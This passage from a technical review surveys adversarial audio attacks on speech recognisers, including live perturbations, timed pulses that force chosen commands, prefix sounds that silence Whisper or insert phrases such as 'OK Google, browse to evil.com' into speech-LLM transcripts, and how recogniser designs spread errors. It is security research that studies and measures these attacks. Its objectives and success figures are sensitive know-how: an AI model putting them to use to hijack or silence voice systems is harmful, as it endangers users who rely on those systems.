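δ(from t + 0.5 s to t + 1 s) = g(x(from t − 2 s to t))

The network repeats the step half a second later with the newest 2 seconds of audio. Computing each piece of sound takes 0.014 seconds, and the rest of the half-second allows for recording and playback.

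If the system starts when the speaker does, it leaves the first 2.5 seconds of speech undisturbed. With the made-up timings used earlier for the storm sentence, the speaker would finish "there's a heavy storm coming on" before the first disturbance. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adapted the forecasting method to protect voices against cloning and had the same gap, which it covered by playing a precomputed sound over the opening words.

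The network forecasts the perturbation and never tries to forecast the speech. After "there's a heavy storm", a speaker might continue with "coming", "outside" or "tonight". If a system guessed one of these and computed a perturbation for it, the sound might be useless against the others. Chiquier and colleagues considered it infeasible to generate the future speech for this purpose. They trained g directly on the damage done:

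maximise, over g, the average of L(f(x + δ), y)

The symbols are those of the PGD formula, and the recogniser f stays fixed. Similar stretches of past speech have many different continuations in the training data, so training favours a sound that disrupts recognition of many of them at once. Chiquier and colleagues call this hedging the bet. Semantic Gambit, the live attack that Xie and colleagues published in 2026, does rely on predicting the next words.

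Training used 100 hours of LibriSpeech recordings and took about two days on eight graphics cards. The recogniser was DeepSpeech, an older model trained with the CTC loss. Chiquier and colleagues limited the perturbation to 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude and compared its sound to a quiet air conditioner.

The table gives the word error rates they measured on LibriSpeech, with all perturbations at this amplitude. "Late PGD" computes a perturbation for speech the attacker has already heard and plays it over the speech that follows.

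| Attack | DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech with a denoiser | DeepSpeech after adversarial training | Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 12.1% | 18.7% | 3.8% |
| White noise | 12.8% | 12.2% | 19.4% | 3.9% |
| Late PGD | 20.5% | 27.7% | 22.5% | 44.4% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | 80.2% | 47.0% | 52.5% | 28.0% |
| PGD with the whole recording | 100.9% | 28.0% | 82.8% | 94.5% |

On plain DeepSpeech, the forecast perturbation's effect was much closer to that of the offline attack than to that of late PGD. Chiquier and colleagues also gave late PGD an advantage by ignoring its computing time, which was more than three seconds for every two seconds of speech. White noise at 12.5 times the amplitude of the forecast perturbation still did less harm, with an error rate of 47.1%.

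Adding a language model, which steers the recogniser towards likely word sequences, lowered the error rate on clean speech to 9.6% but raised the rate under attack to 87.6%. Chiquier and colleagues found that the language model often split a garbled non-word into two real words, which adds an insertion to the error count.

The attack disrupted long words most, and recognition of "remembered" failed almost completely. Common short words such as "the" and "they" were the hardest to disrupt. Listeners could still follow the conversation. People who transcribed the speech by hand made only 4% more errors with the attack than without it, although Chiquier and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

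Chiquier and colleagues use the word "streaming" to describe the problem, but their experiments include no rule for committing text and do not measure when a word became final. The experiments show what a live attacker can do to the transcript of a recording. The paper also gives no error rates by position in the sentence, so we do not know how many errors fell on words spoken before the first disturbance. A recogniser that commits early might have committed those words before the disturbance could change them.

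### How closely the sound fits the speech

Chiquier and colleagues tested whether the network was adapting its noise to each speaker or producing one noise that worked on everyone. When they played over each recording the noise computed for a different speaker, the error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%.

The clean error rate was 11.3%, so about a third of the added errors remained after the swap and did not depend on a match between the sound and the speech. The other two-thirds did, but the test can't show which features had to match, because a swap changes the speaker's voice, the words and their timing all at once.

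In other tests, delay weakened the attack. Chiquier and colleagues took a network trained to attack with no delay and played its output progressively later. The recognizer's error rate fell gradually, but by more than the shorter attack time alone could explain. When they trained a new network for each delay, longer delays still caused fewer errors. The half-second delay they chose worked better than 0.75 or 1 second. An attacker with slow equipment therefore loses some of the benefit of listening to the speaker.

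### Unknown recognisers and two defences

The perturbation also worked, though less strongly, on Wav2Vec2, a recogniser not used to train the attack. It raised the error rate from 3.8% to 28.0%, an increase of 24 percentage points, compared with 69 on DeepSpeech. White noise at about six times the amplitude raised the Wav2Vec2 error rate to 22.0%. Late PGD did more harm, but it used Wav2Vec2's own parameters, which a person being eavesdropped on would not normally have. These results show transfer to only one other model, and the Wav2Vec2 test did not involve early commitment.

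Chiquier and colleagues tried two defences, one of which was a denoiser, a separate network meant to remove noise before recognition. It cut the error rate to 47.0% under an adaptive attack, for which they had retrained the attack network with the denoiser in place.

In the same column, the live attack did more damage than PGD with access to the whole recording, which reached only 28.0%. An offline attacker could always play the same sound as the live one, so 28.0% cannot be the most an offline attacker can achieve. The PGD baseline ran for only 30 steps with the denoiser and 10 without it, so it probably understates how much an attacker gains from having the whole recording in advance.

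The second defence, adversarial training, trains the recogniser on attacked audio as well as clean audio. Half of each training batch contained perturbations from three steps of PGD. The error rate under Neural Voice Camouflage fell to 52.5%, but the error rate on clean speech rose from 11.3% to 18.7%. Chiquier and colleagues report in one passage that they retrained the attack against this recogniser, and in another that they did not. If they did not, an attack adapted to the recogniser could push the error rate above 52.5%.

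### Precomputed sounds with no fixed timing

An attacker using a universal perturbation doesn't have to predict the words, but still doesn't know when the person will speak. A sound trained for the first half-second of a command may be useless if it plays in the middle. The attacker could use a prepended perturbation, which plays just before the speech starts, but this still requires good timing.

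Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, made uncertain timing part of the training. They computed a pulse of half a second and shifted it by a random delay τ at each training step:

minimise, over δ, the average over x and τ of L(f(x + shift(δ, τ)), y*)

The label y* is the command the attacker wants, and τ can be any value that keeps the pulse within the recording. Other terms in the formula kept the pulse quiet and made it sound like birdsong, which a listener might mistake for a phone notification.

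Li and colleagues mainly attacked the same kind of ten-command recogniser as Gong and colleagues. They also attacked a speaker-identification system, with similar results. In tests on audio files, they moved the pulse through each recording in one-millisecond steps. On average, 96.8% of attempts produced the exact command the attacker wanted, and pulses longer than 0.2 seconds succeeded more than 90% of the time. Simple filters offered no real protection. When they rounded the audio samples very coarsely, the attack still succeeded 96.8% of the time, while accuracy on clean commands dropped from 87% to 74%.

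A disturbance anywhere in the recording can change the result because the recogniser combines the features of the entire second into one decision and commits to nothing before the end.

The pulse is also less universal than its name suggests. Li and colleagues computed a separate pulse for each of the 90 pairs of spoken and desired commands, and trained each one only on recordings of that spoken command. To turn "stop" into "go" reliably, the attacker has to expect "stop". This weakens any comparison with the 43.5% that Gong and colleagues reported, because their attacker did not know the command in advance. Li and colleagues also used ten times as much sound and had full knowledge of the model's parameters.

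Full sentences were much harder to attack. Li and colleagues tried the method on DeepSpeech and turned "kitchen lights off" into "unlock the door" with a single pulse over the word "kitchen". The effect usually faded after two or three words, and an eight-word command needed two pulses. They presented these examples as a proof of concept, reported no success rates, and did not test a recogniser that fixes its text early.

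### Making a short sound control a longer sentence

In *SpecPatch*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022) traced the short reach of such pulses to how CTC models are trained. These models label every frame, but a half-second pulse can change the labels only in and near that half-second. If the attacker's target sentence requires different labels later in the audio, the optimisation stalls because the pulse cannot change them.

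The solution was to set the target to the desired command followed by whatever the recogniser would produce anyway from the later frames, so the attack only had to change words the pulse could affect. In one example, the speaker says "close the window and curtains" and the attacker wants "open the door". The usual method still produced "open curtains" after 500 rounds. With the new target, the recogniser wrote "open the door window …" within 300 rounds. A half-second sound could now determine about four words, up from fewer than two.

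The leftover words still spoil the command. Guo and colleagues remove them with a second sound, a series of very short, quiet pulses repeated often enough that every spectrogram frame contains one. They trained these pulses to make the recogniser output only blanks. The pulses also block corrections, such as a user saying "stop" after hearing the wrong response.

The command sound was trained on about 50,000 clips of single speech sounds, covering the 44 phonemes of English, instead of on full sentences, to prepare it for unknown speech. The training goal also averages over different positions of the sound to handle unknown timing, as in the work of Li and colleagues.

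Guo and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech2, another recurrent CTC recogniser, whose parameters they knew. They took 6,300 recorded sentences and added sounds for ten commands at random positions. The recogniser wrote only the desired text in 86.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the command. It never transcribed the original sentence correctly.

These rates describe complete transcripts, and Guo and colleagues did not test a recogniser that commits text early. Their method mutes the entire original speech, so a live attacker would have to start the muting before the first word. If the muting started late, the recogniser would keep any words it had already committed, and the transcript would contain them as well as the attacker's command.

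Chiquier and colleagues argue against universal perturbations for a different reason. The sound is always the same, so a defender who knows it can subtract it from the recording. In their work on voice cloning, Wang and colleagues found that a short sound repeated throughout the speech worked only when it was strong, and that a longer one tended to fit the training recordings too closely. They kept the precomputed sound for the opening and used forecasts for the rest.

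### What has worked through a loudspeaker

An attack on someone else's live speech has to work over the air, and many well-known attacks do not. According to *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted* (2019), the 2018 attack by Carlini and Wagner failed when played through a loudspeaker. Zhan and colleagues add that the attack targeted a non-streaming recogniser.

Chiquier and colleagues tested Neural Voice Camouflage in real rooms by recording a person speaking in two places while a loudspeaker played the perturbation. They show several damaged transcripts but report no error rate for these recordings, so the 80.2% applies only to sound added to audio files. They did not model room acoustics in training, reasoning that strong echo makes recognisers fail anyway.

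Li and colleagues prepared their pulse for playback more thoroughly, removing frequencies that loudspeakers reproduce badly and training it with 218 measured room echoes and 92 recordings of background noise. They then played recorded commands through a loudspeaker held by a volunteer, and the pulse through another loudspeaker 2.6 to 2.7 metres from the microphone. The pulse was quieter than the speech, at 50 to 55 decibels compared with about 60.

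The attack on the command recogniser succeeded in 91 to 92% of attempts in an office and 87% in a bedroom. In a car, it succeeded in all 50 attempts when parked with the engine off and in 39 of 50 at 30 to 40 miles per hour.

In the most realistic test, four people spoke commands into a phone while a laptop or loudspeaker played the pulse. The phone's recogniser output the attacker's command in 237 of 240 trials. The success rate fell to 64% when the pulse was played at 45 decibels, close to the background noise. In another test, it fell from 100% at 1 metre to 62% at 5 metres. These results are strong evidence that a precomputed sound can hijack the recognition of live speech, but they cover only a recogniser that chooses between ten words.

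Guo and colleagues tested the attack on full transcription through a loudspeaker. They played the sound for "open the door" from a phone one metre from the victim, ten times at each volume, in a home, on a street and in a dining hall. In the home, 20% of attempts succeeded when the sound was quieter than the background noise, 40% when it was about as loud, and 80% when it was 10 decibels louder. At that level, the recogniser also got the user's own words wrong every time.

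Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 100% in their abstract, but this depends on the volume. The attack reached 100% when the sound was as loud as the user's speech, and stopped working when the sound was 20 decibels quieter. When both the sound and the speech were loud, the rate dropped to 40%. Guo and colleagues list the short range and the dependence on one type of model as limitations.

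These volumes also cast doubt on how well Neural Voice Camouflage works in a room. A perturbation limited to 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude has a peak 42 decibels below that of the speech. The comparison is inexact, because making a transcript wrong is easier than forcing a chosen command and the two ratios measure slightly different things. Still, ordinary room noise could easily mask a sound that faint, and a few example transcripts are not enough to rule that out.

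## Which recogniser designs let an early disturbance spoil later words?

How far a disturbance spreads depends on what the recogniser carries forward from one moment to the next. The pulse that Li and colleagues played over the word "kitchen" stopped affecting DeepSpeech's output after two or three words. With other recognisers, a few seconds of adversarial audio can erase everything the speaker says afterwards from the transcript.

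### How a disturbance travels forward

Part of the answer lies in the encoder. A recurrent encoder, the older type, keeps a state s and updates it with every frame x:

s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t)

In a recurrent encoder, noise in frame 10 changes the state s_10, which feeds into s_11, and so on until the effect fades. In an encoder with attention layers, the vector for a late frame can depend directly on an early frame. Streaming encoders have the same weakness, because a limit on look-ahead restricts the use of later audio but not earlier audio.

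An early disturbance can also spoil later words through the text already written. Transducers and attention encoder-decoders condition each new piece of text on the earlier ones. If noise turns "heavy" into "every" in the storm sentence, the model must then score "storm" as a continuation of "there's a every". Such phrases are rare in its training data, so it may pick a different word even though the sound of "storm" is clean. A CTC model's decoder does not use earlier labels, so it cannot pass on a mistake in this way. Early commitment makes the problem worse for the other two designs, because beam search can no longer drop "every" when later speech makes it unlikely, and the word influences all the text that follows.

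A sound can also make an attention encoder-decoder drop the rest of an utterance from the transcript by holding the attention weights at the beginning of the recording and triggering the end-of-sentence symbol early. CTC models and transducers have to step through every frame, so an attacker who wants no text must make them output a blank at each one.

### One sound against three models

In 2021, Lu and colleagues at Google compared the three families under nearly equal conditions. They trained three small recognisers on LibriSpeech, each with about ten million parameters. The recognisers had different decoders but the same encoder design, a 16-layer Conformer, which combines attention with filters applied to neighbouring frames.

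Each model and target text had a single universal perturbation, four seconds long, computed using the model's parameters and the 281,241 training utterances. An additive perturbation plays over the first four seconds of the utterance, while a prepended one plays before the speech and leaves it unaltered. An attack counted as a success only if the whole transcript matched the target. The table shows success rates on the 2,620 recordings of LibriSpeech's cleaner test set.

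| Target and placement | Attention encoder-decoder | Transducer | CTC model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty transcript, sound added | 99.35% | 14.66% | 3.28% |
| Empty transcript, sound prepended | 99.54% | 41.18% | 1.26% |
| "thank you", sound added | 98.74% | 1.85% | 0.00% |
| "thank you", sound prepended | 99.92% | 35.65% | 0.00% |

The attention encoder-decoder failed almost every time. In one attacked recording, Lu and colleagues found that the model's attention weights were concentrated on the beginning of the audio. The model output the attacker's target text, then the end-of-sentence symbol, and skipped the remaining frames.

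Even with this model, cutting a transcript short was much easier than dictating a long one. A prepended sound produced "to be or not to be" on 67% of recordings, but the ten-word version ending in "that is the question" on only 1.6%. No recording yielded a 26-word target sentence about Sisyphus.

Lu and colleagues mention no limit on their encoders' look-ahead and no rule for committing text, and the attention decoder could draw on every frame, so their results should be read as results for complete recordings. A streaming transducer might do better or worse.

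### Why the transducer fails more often when the sound comes first

When the four-second perturbation played over the speech, the attack on the transducer succeeded far less often on utterances longer than four seconds. The transducer still produced words from the clean frames at the end, and a single word was enough to make the attack fail, because its goal was an empty transcript.

Prepended sound worked about equally well on short and long utterances. A model that is already failing when the first word arrives can keep failing for as long as the person talks. Lu and colleagues suggest that the sound puts the decoder's recurrent network into a bad state, after which the model can no longer align text with audio. They report no measurements of those states, so this remains a hypothesis.

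This explanation fits "thank you" better than the empty transcript. The network that summarises a transducer's earlier output changes state only when the model outputs text. If the model has output nothing, this network is in the same state as at the start of any clean recording. The failure must then come from the encoder, whose vectors for the clean speech have to be wrong enough to keep the blank as the highest-scoring output. The CTC model had an encoder of the same design and resisted the disturbance, but Lu and colleagues trained each encoder separately with its own loss, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the decoder's effect.

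Even without an attack, four seconds of pure silence before each utterance raised the attention model's WER from 4.9% to 11.9% and the transducer's from 2.6% to 4.5%. The CTC model's WER stayed at 3.6%.

The gap between the transducer and the attention model is wider than the attack success rates alone show, because the sound used against the transducer was also louder. Its peak was about two-thirds of the speech's peak in the prepended attack and twice the speech's peak in the additive one. When Lu and colleagues capped the prepended sound at about 12% of the highest value a 16-bit recording can hold, its success rate at forcing an empty transcript fell from 41.18% to 28.63%. At 6%, the tightest limit they tried, the sound's peak was about an eighth of the speech's and the success rate fell to 3.32%. The prepended sound that silenced the attention model had a peak of about 3% of the speech's.

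### Robust against which attack?

The ranking reversed when Lu and colleagues tried to cause any transcription errors rather than produce a target sentence. They computed universal perturbations that maximised each model's loss on the correct transcript. On the cleaner test set, the WER rose to 76.0% for the attention model, 87.5% for the transducer and 106.1% for the CTC model. On the harder set, it was about 100% for both the attention model and the transducer, and 121.2% for the CTC model.

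A CTC model can therefore resist an attack meant to produce an empty transcript and still output gibberish under one meant only to cause errors. Lu and colleagues don't report error rates by position, so it is unclear how far the errors spread. Many inserted words during the four disturbed seconds can be enough to push the error rate for a whole sentence above 100%.

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) compared CTC models with attention encoder-decoders under offline attacks, which tailor each perturbation to a single recording. The encoder-decoders made fewer errors under untargeted PGD, and forcing them to output a chosen sentence took louder noise. The paper suggests that this advantage may be an illusion, since very deep models can give an attacker poor gradients without being any safer.

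Attacks can also silence CTC models. In 2022, Guo and colleagues silenced DeepSpeech2 with repeated pulses that reached every frame. The resistance that Lu and colleagues found applies to a sound shorter than the speech, which has to affect frames it does not overlap.

### Transducers that lose words without an attacker

Some transducers drop long stretches of speech just because the audio differs from their training data. In *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio*, Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) studied a streaming transducer whose eight recurrent encoder layers used only past audio. They trained it on spoken search queries, half of them shorter than 4.8 seconds. Its word error rate was 4.9% on such queries, 48.6% on computer-read audiobook passages, which were acoustically simple but much longer (median 62 seconds), and 67.0% on YouTube videos.

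The 2019 paper *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models* found almost the same error rates with a model trained on search queries. On long, unfamiliar recordings, most of the errors were missing words because the model output runs of blanks instead of text, which is also what an attacker who wants an empty transcript tries to cause.

To find the cause, Chiu and colleagues trained all parts of the streaming model for 50,000 steps and then continued training only some of them. The WER on the audiobook passages was 14.0% when they updated only the network that summarises earlier output, but 48.7% when they updated only the encoder, because the encoder had adapted too closely to short queries.

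*SegAug* (2025) reports that transducers still commonly delete words on unfamiliar input, but attributes this to the model's internal estimates of likely word sequences, which it learns only from the training transcripts. Both explanations can be true. The freezing experiment is more direct evidence, though it concerns recurrent encoders from 2020.

Beam search can make a temporary weakness permanent. Chiu and colleagues show an example from a second transducer, a non-streaming one that used the whole recording. Early in a YouTube video, its list of candidates included "hey guys i don't know a" and an empty transcript. The empty candidate stayed on the list, and phrases that extended it gradually replaced the others. Several contained "subscribe", a word that is common in the training data but that nobody says in the recording. By then the search had dropped the correct opening and could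 not recover it. A live system that commits only the words shared by all candidates could not have committed any text while the empty candidate remained, because it shares no words with the others.

Chiu and colleagues reduced the streaming model's WER on YouTube from 67.0% to 25.3% by changing its training, though its WER on search queries rose slightly, to 5.1%. They hid random parts of the training spectrograms, added noise to the model's parameters and started some training examples from the encoder state left by an earlier recording. Starting from a leftover state resembles what happens after a prepended attack, but they did not test adversarial audio. Hiding parts of the spectrogram is not enough by itself, because Lu and colleagues trained their transducer that way and the attack still worked.

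Chiu and colleagues call a model streaming if it produces and updates its text with every frame. They describe no point at which the text becomes final, so these experiments show errors in a streaming encoder but not which errors a live system would have finalised. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published adversarial attack on a transducer that finalises its text early. The failures on ordinary audio make it plausible that an early disturbance could stop such a system from producing text, but nobody has measured how loud or long the sound would have to be.

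### Recognisers built on language models

Newer recognisers often feed the encoder's output into a large language model, which writes the transcript token by token. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. It adapted an earlier attack that stops Whisper from transcribing, computing a sound that makes the end-of-text token the most probable first output. The recognisers received this sound and the speech after it as one complete recording, so the tests do not cover text fixed before the speaker has finished.

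Longer versions of the sound silenced Qwen2-Audio more often. At 0.64 seconds the sound never silenced the model, although it raised the WER on LibriSpeech's harder test set from 6.6% to 22.1%. At 1.6 seconds it silenced the model on 95.5% of recordings, and at 3.2 seconds on all of them. These figures are for greedy decoding, but a beam search with five candidates gave almost no protection.

Beam search helped Granite-Speech, reducing the share of recordings on which the 3.2-second sound silenced the model from 98.5% with greedy decoding to 46.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to a setting that favours longer transcripts. With beam search, the word error rate was still 58.4%, and the model sometimes repeated invented phrases.

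In another experiment, a sound trained to silence Qwen2-Audio only when the speaker was a woman silenced 92.2% of women's recordings and 14.7% of men's. A version that targeted speech by language silenced 85.4% of English recordings and no Chinese ones. The sound ends before the person starts to speak, so its effect must depend on the speech that comes later. A prepended sound can therefore change how the model responds to later speech, not just stop the decoder immediately.

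In October 2026, Liu, Innuganti and Yan ran a broader comparison of 13 open recognisers in *GhostPrefix*. They computed a separate sound for each combination of model and goal. One goal was to insert "Give me a wrong answer" at the beginning and leave the rest of the transcript unchanged. Another was to replace the whole transcript with "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The table gives the range across models in each group. "Change to the rest" is the word error rate of the remaining text, measured against the transcript without an attack.

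| Recognisers | Phrase inserted | Change to the rest | Whole transcript replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CTC models | 94.2–99.9% | 1.1–4.4% | not reported |
| Two Omnilingual ASR models with a language-model decoder | 99.9–100% | 2.0–2.1% | 91.5–91.8% |
| Six Whisper models | 92.1–99.7% | 10.3–20.8% | 83.9–99.6% |

The inserted phrase shows that CTC models are open to a targeted attack in the part of the audio that the attacker controls. A one-second sound was enough, but a 0.25-second sound failed almost completely on all four models that Liu, Innuganti and Yan tested at that length, including two CTC models. They argue that a CTC model keeps the effect of a short sound local, while other decoders spread it. They report no attempt to replace a CTC model's whole transcript, so the blank cell in the table is not evidence for this argument.

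Their attack on Omnilingual ASR, a recogniser from Meta, used the same length and amplitude limit on the versions with a CTC decoder and those with a language-model decoder. The language-model versions changed no more of the later text than the CTC versions did, which shows that writing text token by token does not automatically spread the damage. The result does not show how much damage an attacker could cause by trying, because the attacker had trained these sounds to leave the later words alone. When the goal was only to corrupt the transcript, the same language-model versions reached a WER of 151% and 181%.

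The sounds also worked through a loudspeaker in rooms and a car, inserting the phrase in 91.5% of attempts and replacing the transcript in 89.5%. In the rooms, the loudspeaker stood only 10 to 20 cm from the laptop that recorded the speech. Liu, Innuganti and Yan call the setting "streaming" because people were speaking live. They do not describe any of the 13 recognisers as committing text before the utterance ends, and they tested no transducers.

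### Why a chosen sentence rarely carries over to another recogniser

All the targeted attacks in this section used the parameters of the recogniser they attacked. An attacker without them can compute the sound on a different model and hope that it transfers, but this has usually failed for targeted attacks. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and an attention encoder-decoder.

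A perturbation made for one recogniser can fail even on a close copy. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) tested copies of one recogniser trained from different random starting values. The target was the transcript that the model already ranked second most likely, which was nearly identical to the correct one. A quiet perturbation produced the target on another copy in 6.5% of cases, and a louder one in 40%.

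In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) investigated why audio made to fool one speech recogniser rarely fools another. They began with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they switched to tiny recognisers for one-second recordings of spoken digits. They trained five copies with identical settings and made audio that forced each copy to output a wrong digit. The same audio produced the same wrong digit on the other copies 42% of the time. They then changed one part of the design at a time.

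| Change to the digit recogniser | Targeted attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One answer per recording instead of a label for each frame | 99% |
| No recurrent layer | 88% |
| No hand-designed frequency analysis | 60% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

When a recogniser labels each frame, the attacker needs the other model to give the right letter in many frames, and a few wrong ones can ruin the target. The last row fits this explanation. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer about 3% of the time, close to the 4% that Abdullah and colleagues measured. On the same assumption, a sentence of ordinary length would almost never transfer.

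The recurrent layer lets a disturbance reach later words in a model the attacker knows, but it makes the same sound less likely to work on a model the attacker doesn't know. Abdullah and colleagues measured this only on toy recognisers, which all had the complete recording.

Studies disagree about how general the barrier is. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that earlier perturbations may have fitted DeepSpeech too closely, and that making them more robust matters more than choosing a similar model. However, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* shows that targeted attacks do transfer between recognisers first trained on large amounts of untranscribed audio. Many current systems start from such models, so the failures with DeepSpeech don't reliably predict whether attacks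 will transfer between them.

Attackers who only want to cause errors face a much lower barrier, as the 2026 attacks by Nafez and colleagues on private recognisers showed.

The GhostPrefix work includes an accidental test of whether a targeted attack transfers to live captions. In a demonstration, the sound made a Whisper-based voice assistant transcribe "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the capital of the United States. Zoom was transcribing the same room, and its text contained only the question. Liu, Innuganti and Yan present this as a sign that people would not notice the sound. It also shows that a sound computed for Whisper failed on a commercial live system, although a single trial is little evidence of how often it would fail.

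## What can an attacker gain when text is fixed early?

Most of the attacks described so far damage a transcript whether or not the recogniser fixes text early. Fixing text early could make them worse by preventing the recogniser from correcting a mistake as it hears more, but so far this has only been argued, not demonstrated. A live system can also stop writing while the person is still talking, or fall so far behind that its text is useless. Researchers have silenced recognisers and slowed them down, but in tests that used complete recordings.

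### Mistakes that later speech would have corrected

Suppose a recogniser f commits the word at position k at time t. Let x′ be the attacked recording and x′(0…t) the part of it that has arrived by then. Early commitment is to blame for a wrong word if

word k of f(x′(0…t)) is wrong, and word k of f(x′) is right

If the word is wrong in both the live transcript and the one made after the speaker finishes, the attack would also have worked on a recogniser that waited for the end. The live transcript of the clean speech must also have the word right. Otherwise the error is an ordinary streaming mistake that happens without an attack, like those Jia and colleagues counted on clean speech.

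Suppose a short noise covers "heavy" in the storm sentence, which is spoken between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, and the recogniser transcribes it as "every". The recogniser processes audio in one-second chunks and commits whatever its two latest transcripts have in common. To show what an attack would have to achieve, the table compares a mistake that lasts for two updates with one that lasts for only one. The transcripts are made up, and the example assumes that after a conflict the recogniser keeps its committed words and continues comparing the words that follow them.

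| Audio received | Transcript, mistake lasts two updates | Committed so far | Transcript, mistake lasts one update | Committed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | there's a every store | nothing | there's a every store | nothing |
| 2.0 s | there's a every storm coming in | there's a every | there's a heavy storm coming in | there's a |
| 3.0 s | there's a heavy storm coming on i cried | there's a every storm coming | there's a heavy storm coming on i cried | there's a heavy storm coming |

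If the mistake lasts for two updates, "every" becomes final at 2.0 seconds, and the correct transcript at 3.0 seconds can't change it. If the other 11 words are transcribed correctly, the live transcript has a WER of 8%, while the same model makes no errors on the complete attacked recording. If the mistake lasts for only one update, it is corrected before it becomes final.

The mistake also has to be the same in both transcripts. If the transcript at 2.0 seconds had "any" where the previous one had "every", the system would commit neither word. An attack that produces different gibberish at each update would keep an agreement rule from committing text, rather than make it commit wrong words. Greedy decoding has no such check, so a single wrong output is enough to commit an error.

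An attacker can affect how a word is transcribed by playing sound after the word ends, as long as the system hasn't fixed the text yet. "Heavy" ends at 0.8 seconds but isn't fixed until 2.0 seconds, which gives the attacker another 1.2 seconds.

Targeting one particular word in live speech is hard because the attacker doesn't know when it will come. *GhostWord* (2026) discusses this problem for backdoor attacks, in which a recogniser has learned during training to respond to a secret trigger sound. It suggests that software between the microphone and the recogniser could hold back audio in chunks of 2 to 10 seconds, find the word and insert the trigger before passing the chunk on. The main evaluation used complete recordings. In live captioning, the attacker's delay would add to the commitment delay, and people used to seeing text within a second or two might notice.

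### Decoding the same attack twice

A fairly simple experiment could measure this harm. The experimenter would run one model on the same attacked audio twice, once live and once with the complete recording, and compare the word error rates. Live decoding is usually somewhat less accurate even without an attack, so the experimenter would repeat both runs on clean speech and subtract the ordinary gap:

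extra harm = (WER live − WER full, attacked) − (WER live − WER full, clean)

Without an attack, Whisper-Streaming's error rate was 0.2 points higher live than with the whole recording. If an attack raised the rates to, say, 30% live and 25% with the whole recording, early commitment would account for 4.8 points of the increase in the live error rate.

Early commitment can cause errors, but it also protects words that were final before the hostile sound arrived. The difference in errors between the live run and the full run can hide both effects. If 40 words in a thousand go wrong only in the live run and 40 others only in the full run, the difference is zero even though early commitment affected 80 words. The experimenter should therefore count the two groups separately.

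In an attack on a live system, a mistake only has to last until the word becomes final, so a perturbation computed to ruin the transcript of a complete recording is probably not the most damaging one. An experiment that only reused existing perturbations could therefore underestimate the harm. A fair experiment would also compute new perturbations against the live decoder.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest in aim is by Xie and colleagues, who describe real-time recognisers as having to decide on incomplete information. Their live attack, Semantic Gambit, transcribes the speech so far and uses the language model Llama 3 to predict up to 15 tokens of what comes next. It then uses both the sound and the prediction to generate three seconds of noise. Its strongest setting raised the WER of a Wav2Vec2 recogniser from 2.05% to 35.63%.

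However, the 35.63% figure comes from scoring the transcript of the whole utterance, so it does not reflect the mistakes that early commitment would have made final or the words it would have protected. The figure could be too low or too high for a system that commits early.

### Silencing Whisper

There is much better evidence that a short sound can make a recogniser write nothing. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that, when played before the speech, makes Whisper output its end-of-text token straight away.

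Raina and colleagues computed one sound for each of eight Whisper models, from "tiny" to "medium", and tested it on LibriSpeech recordings not used to compute it. The sound left the transcript empty for 97.8% to 99.7% of recordings, depending on the model. A random sound of the same length had no such effect. The computed sound never exceeds 2% of the maximum amplitude, and the researchers expect it to resemble static.

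The few recordings that the attack did not completely silence were mostly long. With the medium model, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the silenced recordings. The attack still cut the transcripts of the longer recordings to 25 words on average. It mostly removed words and rarely substituted or inserted any, so the remaining text would have looked normal to a reader.

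Each sound also worked on other kinds of speech, including TED talks and television broadcasts, where it silenced its model on at least 92% of recordings. The sounds were less reliable when Whisper translated speech instead of transcribing it. The sound for the medium model then silenced it on 11% to 51% of recordings, depending on the language. Raina and colleagues consider it unlikely that a sound computed for one Whisper model would silence another.

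In all these tests, Whisper received the complete recording. In a live system, the effect would depend on the software around the model. If the hostile sound were at the start of Whisper-Streaming's audio buffer, every run might return an empty transcript, and the program would have no text to commit. Without a finished sentence, it would also have no point at which to cut off old audio, so the hostile sound could stay at the start of the buffer. In this way, 0.64 seconds of sound could plausibly prevent a much longer stretch of speech from being transcribed, but this is untested.

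An attacker who has the whole recording can also make CTC models output no text. Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that this was easier on DeepSpeech than forcing a chosen phrase. A perturbation 45 dB below the speech was enough to keep any spoken phrase out of the transcript.

### Quieter sounds and partial transcripts

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) examined how far an attacker could reduce the sound that makes Whisper return an empty transcript. In tests on recordings of TED talks, a sound at a quarter of the amplitude that Raina and colleagues had allowed still emptied 100% of the transcripts from the small English model "tiny.en" and 98% of those from the larger "small.en".

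They also moved a 0.4-second sound to different points in the recording, which is relevant to whether a live attacker could use it. The table shows the share of transcripts that were empty.

| Start of the sound | small.en | tiny.en |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 s | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 s | 66.5% | 18.0% |
| 1.5 s | 4.1% | 91.2% |

The sound worked on both models only when it came at the very beginning. When it came later, the results showed no clear pattern and may be partly due to chance. Wong and Shen ran most experiments only once, and the tiny model's result fell from 99.5% to 80.4% in another experiment with apparently the same settings. Still, the results suggest that a live attacker would need good timing or would have to repeat the sound.

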